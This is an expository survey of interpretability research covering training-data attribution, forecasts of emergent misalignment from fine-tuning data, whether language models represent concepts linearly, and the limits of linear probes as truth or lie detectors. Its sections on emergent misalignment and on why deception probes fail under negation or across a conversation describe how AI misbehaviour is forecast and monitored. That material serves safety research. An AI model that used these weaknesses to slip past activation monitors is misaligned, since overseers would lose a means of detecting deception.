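To test MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom removed random subsets of the training data, retrained, and computed the rank correlation between predicted and actual test losses. With 1% of the data removed, the correlation was 0.96 for an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.25 for the best earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a two-billion-weight language model fine-tuned to follow instructions, the correlation was 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than chance. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes in loss well, whereas the earlier methods were wrong by orders of magnitude. MAGIC became less accurate as the share of data removed rose towards 20%, as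 expected from a Taylor expansion.

MAGIC requires training to respond smoothly to changes in the data weights, and many standard training recipes do not. One remedy is to start the calculation a few hundred steps into training, but this leaves out the effect of the earliest data. Each test example also takes three to five times as much compute as training the model, so applying MAGIC to thousands of outputs would take a very large amount. Removing random examples is a milder test than removing all the examples that teach a certain behaviour, as a developer might want to do. A correlation measured on random subsets does not show how accurate the estimate would be for such a concentrated change.

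Methods that need less compute remain the practical choice for pretraining data. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) checked three of them by retraining GPT-2-type models on controlled splits of the data. The examples that the methods ranked as influential were relevant on average, but did not always contain the grammatical pattern or fact in question. Such rankings are therefore reasonable for choosing which documents to inspect, but are weak evidence that a particular document caused an output.

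### Forecasting changes in a model's character

Fine-tuning a language model on narrowly bad data, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated questions, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Persona vectors, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2025, are one way to try to predict this before training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a persona vector as the difference between a model's average activations in responses that show a trait and in responses that don't. Developers can project proposed training data onto the vector to get a score, and a high score suggests that fine-tuning may strengthen the trait.

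This forecast relies on two linear assumptions: that the trait corresponds to a direction, and that training moves the model along it in proportion to the score. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) gives reason for caution about both. The study fine-tuned 24 copies of an eight-billion-parameter model, each towards a different trait, and measured how the average activations on neutral prompts shifted. About 52% of the length of each shift lay along an axis common to all of them. A projection onto a trait direction can therefore pick up a general effect of fine-tuning as well as the trait.

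Subtracting the common part would not fully solve the problem. All 276 pairs had positive cosines, including the pairs with opposite behaviour. If the shifts for opposite traits were exactly opposite apart from that common part, their cosine would be about 0.52² − (1 − 0.52²) = −0.46.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, used a Taylor expansion in the weights to predict how fine-tuning would change a margin, the log-probability of misaligned answers minus that of aligned ones. For each group of test prompts, Nadaf multiplied the first step of fine-tuning by the gradient of the margin. The result correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with how far the margin moved in runs of up to 375 steps on a 14-billion-parameter model.

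However, most of that correlation reflected how easily each prompt's margin moves under any fine-tuning. The forecasts for insecure code and for the same code presented as teaching material had a correlation of 0.99 across prompts and differed in size by only about 7%. The forecast shift towards misaligned answers was larger for harmless chat data than for insecure code. After training, the models fine-tuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those fine-tuned on the teaching version did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, the reverse of the usual finding. The method ranked prompts well but did not provide the reliable ranking of datasets that a developer would need to choose between them.

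The size of the forecast did not behave linearly either. The slope relating forecast to outcome was almost the same at step 20 as at step 375, whereas the margin would have kept growing with the number of steps if the weights had kept moving in the direction of the first step.

Directions can matter to the outcome of fine-tuning even if they predict it poorly. Nadaf extracted a small set of persona directions before fine-tuning and removed them from the activations throughout training. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. However, the intervention also eliminated the narrow behaviour the data was meant to teach, so it is not yet a practical safeguard. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) proposes a less demanding use, in which developers measure the shift along such directions at each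 saved checkpoint instead of predicting it.

Another option is to have a language model read the data. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of over 5,000 questions, each asking whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would increase a given failure, such as deception. Frontier models that answered directly had an AUC between 0.48 and 0.65. A logistic regression that combined a language model's ratings of the data with past failure rates reached 0.80 on stronger models and datasets held out from training. It was chosen because more flexible methods generalized worse to stronger models. Running persona-vector forecasts on the benchmark's open-weight models would show whether activations contain warning signs that a careful reader of the data would miss.

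## Are concepts represented as directions?

Language models represent many concepts as directions in their activations, but they represent others with a plane or a curve. Some small networks also use a code that separate directions cannot capture. The strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, as people usually state it, is therefore false. A looser version is consistent with most of the counterexamples. Giving up linearity altogether creates a different problem, because researchers can then find almost any algorithm in almost any network.

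### Forms of the hypothesis

Lee and colleagues counted two new papers that used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022 and 447 in 2025, and the papers don't all mean the same thing by it. In Smith's strong form, every feature is represented as a direction, while in the weak form only some are. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) instead splits the hypothesis into two claims, and a counterexample to one may not refute the other. The first claim is that each feature lies along a line, so a single number gives its value. The second is that a layer's activations are a sum of the few active features.

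The causal form concerns pairs of inputs that differ in one concept, such as "king" and "queen". Park and colleagues stated it in three versions: all such pairs share a subspace, a linear probe can measure the concept, and adding a fixed vector can change it. Under the inner product that connects the three, concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and language, have directions at right angles. Lee and colleagues note that critics later observed that even random directions are nearly at right angles in a high-dimensional space, which makes this finding weaker evidence than it first seemed. The causal form doesn't cover every feature. For example, researchers found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of Anthropic's models, but the bridge has no natural opposite.

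### How many features fit in a layer

Superposition means storing more features than a layer has dimensions, along directions that overlap slightly. Suppose the activations are

h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

where zᵢ is the strength of feature i and aᵢ its direction. A linear probe with weights bᵢ returns

bᵢ·h = zᵢ(bᵢ·aᵢ) + Σⱼ zⱼ(bᵢ·aⱼ)

where the sum runs over all features other than i. The first term is the signal and the sum is interference. If at most k of the m features are active at once, *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* gives the number of dimensions needed to recover every feature to within a fixed error, up to constants:

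| How later computation reads the features | Dimensions that are enough | Dimensions that are necessary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linearly | k² log m | (k²/log k) · log(m/k) |
| By any method | k log(m/k) | |

The k² comes from the limit on dot products between directions. If any two directions have a dot product below μ, then k active features with strengths of at most 1 cause an error below kμ. Setting μ = ε/k therefore keeps the error below ε. Random directions can have dot products this small in about 4 ln(m)/μ² dimensions, which is 4k² ln(m)/ε².

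For a million features with five active at once and an error below 0.5, the requirement is about 5,500 dimensions. Squaring the number of features, to a trillion, only doubles the requirement. Doubling the number of active features to ten quadruples it, to about 22,000. The number of dimensions needed therefore depends much more on how many concepts a passage involves than on how many the model represents.

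The nonlinear method in the table searches for the feature strengths that reproduce the activations with the smallest total. It needs fewer dimensions when many features are active, but a network would have to carry out this search to use it. Adding a bias and a simple activation function to each linear probe is closer to what a layer does, but it hardly increases the capacity.

These guarantees cover every possible combination of active features. Interference from random directions partly cancels, so its typical size is about √(k/d), or 0.04 for ten active features in 5,500 dimensions. A network that only has to handle ordinary text could therefore store features linearly in far fewer dimensions than the guarantees require.

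### Separate directions for writing and reading

Each feature in the formula has two vectors, a for writing it into the activations and b for reading it out, and they don't have to point the same way. Suppose a network writes "cat" as (1, 0) and "happy" as (1, 1). The probe (1, −1) reads "cat" perfectly, because its dot product is 1 with the first vector and 0 with the second. The probe (0, 1) does the same for "happy". Accurate reading requires each probe to be at right angles to the other features' writing vectors, but the writing vectors don't have to be at right angles to each other. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* gives an extreme construction in which all the writing vectors point in nearly the same direction and each is almost at right angles to its own probe. This requires long vectors, because if all the vectors have length close to 1, a feature's two vectors must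 point in nearly the same direction.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) gives a further reason not to equate a feature's writing vector with its probe. For example, both might be (1, 1). If we multiply the first coordinate of every activation by 10 and divide the weights that read it by 10, the network still computes the same function. The writing vector becomes (10, 1) and the probe becomes (0.1, 1). Their dot product is still 2, so the probe reads the feature as well as before, but the cosine between them falls from 1 to about 0.2.

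Such a change is possible in a real attention head. The head compares "query" and "key" vectors by their dot product, so a compensating change to the keys can cancel any invertible change to the queries. Yao and colleagues conclude that angles measured within queries or keys give no information about the model's function. This change doesn't affect the residual stream, so angles there may still be informative.

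They want researchers to state which representations count as the same, what kind of object represents the feature, how they found it, and what they claim about it. Their example is a study of refusal in chat models. In one experiment, the researchers added a vector to the activations, so the vector's length mattered. In another, they removed the activations' component along the vector's direction, so its length was irrelevant. Both interventions worked, but they support slightly different claims about the "refusal direction".

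### When the wrong feature looks nonlinear

Word analogies provided early evidence for directions. To complete "man is to king as woman is to …", a program calculates

king − man + woman

from the words' vectors and picks the word whose vector has the highest cosine with the result. The accuracy of one set of such vectors, GloVe, fell from 75% to under 30% on a larger collection of analogies. Directions that capture the relations in one collection evidently do not extend to every relation in the language.

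The Othello network is a more instructive case, because changing the definition of the feature reversed the verdict. Probes did poorly on "black" and "white" but almost perfectly on "mine" and "yours". Write +1 for black and −1 for white, both for a disc and for the player to move. A disc belongs to the player to move if the signs match, so

ownership = disc colour × player's colour

where ownership is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". Multiplying both sides by the player's colour gives

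disc colour = ownership × player's colour

A disc's colour depends on whether it belongs to the player to move and on which colour that player has. If the network stores each of these as +1 or −1 along its own direction, the disc's colour is their product. When all four combinations are equally common, no weighted sum of the two values correlates with their product. A researcher who probed only for black and white might therefore conclude that the network represents the board nonlinearly, although it linearly stores whether each disc belongs to the player to move or to the opponent.

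This was a real discovery, but it also lets defenders of the hypothesis easily explain away any failed linear probe by saying it tested for the wrong feature.

### Circles for days and months

This reply fails for some features, because no single direction can represent them. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if rotating and shifting its coordinates splits it into parts that are statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude are roughly independent, so a place's position reduces to two simpler features. Dog breeds are mutually exclusive, so they reduce to one feature per breed. Points on a circle can't be split in either way, because both coordinates are usually nonzero and each restricts the other, since their squares add up to 1.

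To find such features automatically, they grouped the directions in sparse autoencoders by similarity and scored each group on how hard it was to split. Among 1,000 groups from GPT-2, those for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th, and each formed a circle in calendar order.

A circle is a convenient format for calendar arithmetic. If day n sits at angle 2πn/7, then "two days later" is a turn of about 103 degrees, whatever the starting day, and Sunday leads back to Monday without a special rule. On a straight line, two days after the last day would fall off the end. For a day at angle p and an interval corresponding to angle q, the new position is

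cos(p + q) = cos p · cos q − sin p · sin q

sin(p + q) = sin p · cos q + cos p · sin q

For a fixed interval, this is a linear map of the day's two coordinates. When the interval also varies, the network must multiply the two inputs, which no linear layer can do.

Engels and colleagues then asked models questions about weekdays and months, such as what day is two days from Monday. Llama 3 8B answered 143 of 144 month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 125. On weekday questions, Llama answered 29 of 49 correctly and Mistral answered 31. To test whether the models used the circle, the researchers moved the activation for one day to another day's point on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the other day's entire activation. In Mistral, they also tried positions off the circle and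 found that the answer depended mainly on the angle.

GPT-2 also has the circles, but it answered only 8 weekday questions and 10 month questions correctly. A circle in the activations therefore does not prove that a model can do the arithmetic the circle would make easy.

### Adding instead of rotating

Moving the day's position changes the input to the calculation, but it doesn't show that the model calculates by rotation. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B instead answers "What month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February.

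Their best evidence comes from transplanting activations between prompts at layer 18, where the model combines the two inputs. When they moved the relevant part of the activation from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they moved activations from a month question into an addition prompt, the model answered with the sum, such as 14, in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were too high by exactly 100. In this direction, the transplant never made the model name a month. It also kept 9 distinct from 21, which a rotation around a twelve-month circle would map to the same point.

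The model's errors fit this account. When intervals were within one cycle, it answered 82% of month questions correctly, and most of its mistakes came where the answer wraps past the end of the year. A rotation would handle those cases no differently from the others. Even on some questions that the model got wrong, the transplant often revealed the correct sum, such as 30 for twenty months after October, so the failure was in converting the sum back to a month.

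Circles do appear in the addition itself, but they represent numbers. The model represents a sum by its position on several "clocks" with periods such as 2, 5, 10 and 20. Adding 6 to 8 turns the clock with period 10 from 8 to 4, and the clocks with longer periods distinguish 14 from 4. About 0.2% of the neurons in layer 18, 28 in total, do most of this computation. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, whereas switching off all the other neurons in that layer left it at 86%.

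Kantamneni and Tegmark had already found that GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B represent numbers on a helix, a result that Lee and colleagues list as a counterexample. A helix combines a circle with a coordinate that rises steadily, so it can represent both a number's size and its position in a cycle.

Llama does not add by rotating around its weekday circle. That was a reasonable guess, because small transformers trained only on modular arithmetic do rotate around circles. Feucht and colleagues do not claim that other models add the way Llama does.

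### A ring or seven spokes?

A circle also suggests that the points between Monday and Tuesday mean something. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moved the activation slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday, which they took as a sign of continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced the shifts in Llama-3.1-8B but found little support for that interpretation.

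The shifts were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. The decisive test used sentences like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", after which the model predicts an hour. Moving the day's activation halfway to the next day along the ring changed the predicted hour by about a minute at most. A move of the same length in a direction outside the plane of the ring changed it by one to two hours. The model has a direction for time of day, but it is nearly at right angles to the ring.

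Moving the activation steadily around the ring at layer 2 changed the model's later behaviour in steps, with little change near each day and rapid change between days. Other researchers had seen smooth changes, but they had intervened close to the output, where fewer layers remain to sharpen the differences.

Prompts that were uncertain between two days did not produce activations in the gaps between days either. With prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", activations stayed near the line from the centre to one of the two days and moved inwards as the prompt became less definite. This arrangement is fairly linear, since each day has a direction and confidence determines the length. The seven directions are far from independent, though. If they are evenly spaced around a circle, neighbouring days have a cosine of 0.62 and the most distant pairs have a cosine of −0.90.

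Weekdays are a natural candidate for discrete states because language has only seven names for them. Colours or quantities might behave differently, and Gupta and colleagues leave such cases for future work.

### Counting along a curve

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text of fixed width. The model receives text in chunks, without their character counts, so it has to compute how full the current line is. It represents the running character count, a quantity with many values, as a position along a curve. Attention heads then twist this curve to estimate how much room remains on the line. The model arranges these estimates so that a flat boundary separates cases for breaking the line from cases for continuing it. The researchers confirmed parts of this account by intervening on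 the activations, and they also found character sequences that disrupt the count.

Curvature may make the later linear step easier, because a curved representation can support more linear readouts than a straight one. If counts lay on a straight line, a single threshold could separate high counts from low ones, but it could not separate "about 40" from both lower and higher counts. If the counts lay on a circle, one straight cut could isolate any short range of them.

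Concepts represented as curves cause trouble for sparse autoencoders. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways an autoencoder's dictionary of directions can represent a curve. It can use a small group of directions that span the space containing the whole curve, or many directions that each cover a short stretch of it. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, families of dictionary features represented the count of characters in a line in the second way, with each feature covering a range of counts, much as a place cell fires when an animal is in a particular spot.

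Tiling uses more directions than necessary and can mislead. Suppose a feature can take any position on a circle, and the dictionary can use only one of n evenly spaced directions at a time. The worst error is sin(180°/n) of the circle's radius. With seven directions it is 43%, and reducing it below 10% takes 32, although two coordinates would describe every point exactly. A person reading the dictionary would see 32 apparently separate concepts. Their number would depend on the accuracy the researcher chose, which supports Smith's complaint that a longer list can mean less understanding.

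### Positions stored by size

The most radical counterexample comes from small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and update a single vector as they go. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues trained such networks to read up to nine random tokens and then repeat them. All the networks reached accuracies of 95% to 100%.

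The obvious linear solution gives every position in the sequence its own subspace. The researchers tested whether the network uses this solution by replacing the contents of these supposed subspaces and checking whether the network repeated the altered sequence. They also tested subspaces for pairs of neighbouring tokens, and a third scheme in which all positions share the same directions but differ in scale. The table shows the share of interventions that worked.

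| Proposed code | 48 units | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A subspace for each position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| A subspace for each neighbouring pair | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Shared directions, a scale for each position | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

The shared code works like decimal notation. Writing the digits 3, 7 and 2 at scales of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 gives 3.72. To read the second digit, one must first identify the 3 and subtract it. Multiplying 3.72 by a constant can't isolate the 7, because changes in the first digit always have a larger effect than changes in the second. Csordás and colleagues call this an "onion" representation because one peels off the layers in order.

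Changing a digit is easy, however. Replacing the 7 with a 5 means subtracting 0.2, whatever the other digits are. The researchers' successful intervention worked the same way, by adding the difference between two token vectors, scaled for the position. The onion code is therefore close to linear for writing but strongly nonlinear for reading. The same distinction between reading and writing determines how many features fit in a layer.

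As the networks grew, linear codes replaced the onion codes. Large language models might still use onion codes, because they also have far more to store. The experiment used only nine positions and 30 possible tokens, so it shows that gradient descent can find an onion code but gives little evidence about how often language models use one.

### A wider sense of "linear"

After discussions of an earlier version of their paper, Engels and colleagues agreed that their circles are linear in a wider sense. The circle lies in a plane, and the plane's contents add to those of other features. Their revised hypothesis replaces each direction with a small subspace:

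h = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + …

where fᵢ is now a short vector of numbers, such as the two coordinates of a day, and the columns of the matrix Vᵢ span the feature's subspace. Yao and colleagues defend this reading on mathematical grounds. An invertible linear change of coordinates turns lines into lines and planes into planes, so nothing in the idea of linearity favours one dimension over two. (The same change can squash a circle into an ellipse, so the roundness of the weekday circle is less fundamental than the plane it lies in.)

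The wider version covers circles, helices and probably the counting curve. But any 20 points on a curve fit in a space of at most 19 dimensions, so if dimensions can be added freely, the claim that a feature has a subspace rules out almost nothing. The claim remains informative when the subspace has two or three dimensions and the feature has many more values than that. The onion code is a counterexample even to the wider version, because its positions share one subspace and can't be separated into different ones.

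The difference between a line and a plane still matters for detecting or editing a feature, because a single probe or steering vector covers only one direction in the plane.

### Where linear structure appears

Linear structure seems to depend on how often a model has seen two things together. Merullo and colleagues, whose work Lee and colleagues review, studied facts made up of a subject, a relation and an object, such as France, capital and Paris. They tested whether one matrix W and one vector b could turn the activations for any subject into those for its object:

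h_object = W·h_subject + b

This worked for relations whose subjects and objects often occur together in the training text, such as countries and capitals, but failed for rarer pairings, such as companies and their chief executives. Earlier work had found that models can recall both kinds of fact accurately, so the failure wasn't simply due to missing information. The evidence is correlational, so it doesn't show whether frequent pairing causes the linear structure.

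How well linear methods work also depends on the layer. In a 28-layer language model, probing and steering for traits such as sycophancy and truthfulness worked best at the 15th layer. Yet the existing proofs that training encourages linear structure apply only to the last layer, where a linear step followed by a softmax turns activations into predictions. Lee and colleagues add that most reported nonlinear representations came from the last layer. Nobody has a good explanation for this mismatch between theory and experiment.

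### Whether it lasts through a conversation

Context can shift activations without changing the relations between features. Gupta and colleagues took tens of thousands of web excerpts ending in a weekday and made copies that differed only in the final day. Activations for the same day varied between excerpts by about 0.65 of the radius of the ring the days form, mostly because the surrounding text shifted all seven days together. After the researchers subtracted each excerpt's average, the spread fell to 0.23 and seven clear clusters appeared. The difference between Monday and Tuesday stayed much the same across excerpts, even though both days moved. Such a shift could make a probe with a fixed threshold fail, even though the direction it measures still means the same thing.

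Other features are less stable. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that information a model represents as factual at the start of a conversation can be represented as non-factual by the end, and vice versa. Representations of the conversation's subject could flip, while those of generic information mostly stayed the same. Pushing activations along the same direction also had very different effects at different points in the conversation.

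One possible explanation is that the direction tracks what the model treats as true in the current conversation, for example within a story, rather than what is true in the world. These are the same in most short prompts, so a researcher who found the direction using such prompts could not tell which one it tracks. The representation would still be linear, but its label would be wrong. This would be as serious a failure as nonlinearity for someone who wants to use the direction as a lie detector.

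### What a testable claim has to fix

These cases explain why Lee and colleagues want every claim about linear representation to name a model M, a layer l, a feature f and a distribution of inputs D. The definition of the feature includes a way of scoring errors and a tolerance ε. The feature is linearly represented if some matrix W and vector b satisfy

average over D of loss(W·h_l(x) + b, f(x)) ≤ ε

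where h_l(x) is the activation at layer l and f(x) the feature's true value. A separate condition covers whether the model uses the representation: a specified intervention on it has to change the output in the predicted way.

For example, one could claim that an Othello network's fourth layer linearly represents "mine" and "yours" on positions from ordinary games, with an error of at most 1%. A probe could refute this claim, but there is no such test for the weak hypothesis.

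On this definition, a result counts for or against linearity only in the combination that someone tested. The weekday circle, for example, doesn't undermine a sentiment direction in another model. Yet the largest group of papers in the survey uses the hypothesis to justify a linear tool, often citing results from other layers or features. Their observations still stand, but unless the researchers also tried a nonlinear alternative, they can't tell whether it would have captured the feature better.

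### What happens without any constraint

Trying a nonlinear alternative is difficult. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines a popular way of testing whether a network implements a given algorithm. Researchers look for an invertible map that turns a layer's activations into new coordinates, some of which are supposed to hold the algorithm's intermediate results. They run the network on two inputs, swap those coordinates between the runs, and apply the inverse map. If the output changes as the same swap would change the algorithm's output, they count this as evidence that the network implements the algorithm. Feucht and colleagues used a version of this test that allows only linear maps.

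Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be any invertible function, the test succeeds for any algorithm and any network that solve the task, under fairly mild assumptions. The main ones are that different inputs always produce different activations and that every possible output can be produced by some activation at each layer. Because the activations identify the input, a sufficiently complicated map can itself compute the algorithm's intermediate result and place it in a coordinate. After the swap, the inverse map can return an activation that makes the network give the required answer.

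This also happens in practice, even in networks that cannot do the task. In one experiment, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and it has to name Juana as the recipient. The researchers tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million weights, and the two smallest never learned the task. With a nonlinear map, all the models scored perfectly on the test while their weights were still random. In the largest model, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model's own performance did, and approached 100% only at the end.

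That pattern favours linear maps as a tool, though Sutter and colleagues admit that they cannot support this intuition with an argument. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network itself, which suggests that they had learned part of the task. The advice is to require linearity where there is independent reason to expect it, and otherwise to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity.

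Testing a map on new cases is a useful check. When the names in the test sentences differed from those used to fit the nonlinear map, its accuracy collapsed. The best nonlinear accounts in this section pass comparable tests. The onion code's simple formula for the scale at each position works on sequences outside the data used to fit it. The number clocks in Llama came from probes trained only on addition, but moving activations along them also changed answers about months, weekdays and hours when the push was strong. Researchers can drop linearity in such cases because they have replaced it with another constraint. Repeating the search on a copy of the network with random weights would show how much of a map's success comes from the map alone.

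## What does an accurate linear probe show?

An accurate linear probe shows that a flat boundary separates the labelled examples in a network's activations. It doesn't show that the network uses the labelled property, or that the probe measures the property its designers intended. Probes for truth and deception often score almost perfectly on data like their training data but do poorly on new kinds of lie. But with enough engineering, probes can work on new data, and Google uses them to detect attempted cyberattacks in requests to its Gemini models.

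### Training a probe

To train a probe, researchers run a network on labelled inputs and record the vector of activations h at one layer. They usually fit a logistic regression, which estimates the probability that an input has the property as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

Training the probe adjusts its weights w and constant b to make the correct labels as probable as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights. The network does not change. Researchers then score the probe on examples not used in training, because a linear probe on d activations can usually fit any labels on up to d + 1 examples.

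A more flexible probe may score higher but be less informative about the network. Suppose a layer has two activations, h₁ and h₂, and the inputs form four equally large clusters at (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The label is "yes" if exactly one activation is positive (an exclusive-or). Neither activation is informative by itself, so logistic regression sets both weights to zero and scores 50%. (A line that separates one cluster from the other three would score 75%, the most any line can, but the AUC is 0.5 in every direction.) A quadratic probe, which also receives the product h₁h₂, scores 100%.

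The network in this example stores two properties, and the quadratic probe combines them into a third. This happened with disc colour in the Othello network. A linear probe can compute much less by itself, though it will miss some features with curved representations.

Researchers treat an accurate probe as evidence for three different claims, each of which needs its own test: that the information is in the activations, that the network uses it, and that the probe tracks the named concept rather than something correlated with it.

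### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much of a probe's accuracy could come from the probe itself. They trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can match these tags only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one.

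| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one and memorized nearly all the random tags, so its accuracy is weak evidence about how ELMo represents grammar. Shrinking its hidden layer restored much of the selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, the most popular way to limit such probes, did not reliably improve selectivity.

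Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 versus 26.0). The first layer may make individual words easier to recognize, which helps a probe that memorizes.

A probe's control has to account for the shortcut available in the data. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether patching a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into another run will recover the right answer. Early states in the reasoning succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average AUC margin of 0.284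 for one model and 0.263 for another.

However, random labels don't perfectly isolate the probe's contribution. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that reads out properties by prompting the model. The method scored 74.48% on random word tags, which made it look unselective, although other tests had suggested the opposite. If the activations identify each word, they already contain most of what a probe needs to learn that word's random tag. Low selectivity therefore leaves the source of the accuracy uncertain and doesn't prove that the property is missing.

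### Erasing the information

Researchers can test whether a network uses a property by removing it and seeing what changes. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. They trained a linear probe for a grammatical property, deleted the directions the probe used, and trained another probe on what remained. They repeated this until no linear probe could do better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT's output layer still identified words. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

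| Property | Guessing the commonest label | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy after erasing the property | Word accuracy after erasing random directions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grammatical relation | 11.4% | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 13.2% | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 31.8% | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 86.1% | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
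| Start of a phrase | 59.3% | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

BERT predicted words with about 94% accuracy before anything was erased. Erasing part-of-speech information did far more damage than erasing random directions, so BERT evidently relied on it or on something closely tied to it. A probe could also detect the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, yet erasing that information did no harm. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation (0.085) with the damage from erasure, though six is a small sample.

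The large drop after erasing grammatical relations is weaker evidence than it seems, because the erasure removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and deleting 738 random directions did nearly as much damage.

Phrase boundaries may still matter elsewhere in the network. Elazar and colleagues erased them just before the output, and earlier layers might already have used them. The effect of erasure also depends on the task. When BERT had to predict a hidden word, erasing phrase starts lowered its score by 0.8 points, compared with 0.3 for erasing random directions.

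A model can also use information that linear probes mostly miss. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in a vision model that counts objects, middle-layer activations for the objects affected the answer even though linear probes could barely read the count from them. In the final layers, probes read the count accurately from the same positions, but changing the activations there had no effect on the answer.

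A probe can also find a property that the network uses and still point in a direction that barely affects the network's output. Suppose the activations are (z + n, n/100), where z is the property and n is unrelated variation, and later layers use only the first activation, including its noise, as their estimate of z. The most accurate probe is h₁ − 100h₂, which cancels the noise and recovers z exactly. But its weights, (1, −100), point almost entirely along the second activation. Moving the activations in this direction until the probe's output rises by 1 changes the first activation by only about 0.0001, so the network's output would barely change.

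A penalty on large weights pushes the probe towards the first activation, which makes the reading noisier but closer to what the network uses. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) found that ordinary least-squares probes decoded their targets well but failed intervention tests, even when trained on exhaustive data from a toy transformer. Probes with a suitable penalty largely passed. The paper recommends choosing the strength of the penalty by how well interventions work instead of by accuracy.

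A signal can be used to monitor a behaviour without causing it, as long as the two keep occurring together on new data. Truth probes were an early test of whether they do.

### Truth probes and negation

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced a method for finding a truth direction without labels. It pairs each statement with its negation and looks for a direction along which the two probabilities add up to 1, while ruling out the trivial answer of one half for both. Many properties besides truth would satisfy this condition, such as whether most people would agree with the statement. The method also assumes the model actively evaluates the statement's truth, and the original tests did not include lying.

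Azaria and Mitchell instead used statements labeled true or false. They trained small neural networks, rather than linear probes, on five topics and tested them on a sixth. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) repeated this with a 33-billion-parameter LLaMA model and at first also got good results. Probes on the last layer were 82.6% accurate on scientific facts, a topic left out of training.

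Levinstein and Herrmann then added the word "not" to the statements, and accuracy on negated scientific facts fell to 40.8%, below chance. A probe that ignored the negation completely would have scored about 17%, so the behavior of these probes fell between tracking truth and ignoring "not". Adding the original scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy only to 52.6%. They concluded that the probes had learned a feature that correlates with truth in simple sentences but not in general.

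*Truth is universal*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers a geometric explanation. Write τ = +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p = +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The part of the activations that separates true from false is then roughly

τ·g + τ·p·q

where g is a general truth direction and q a direction whose meaning flips under negation. A probe trained only on affirmative statements sees p = 1 throughout, so it learns the sum g + q. If g and q are at right angles, the probe's reading on a negated statement is τ(|g|² − |q|²), which has the wrong sign whenever q is longer than g. Training on both kinds of statement in equal numbers separates the two directions, and g by itself then works for both.

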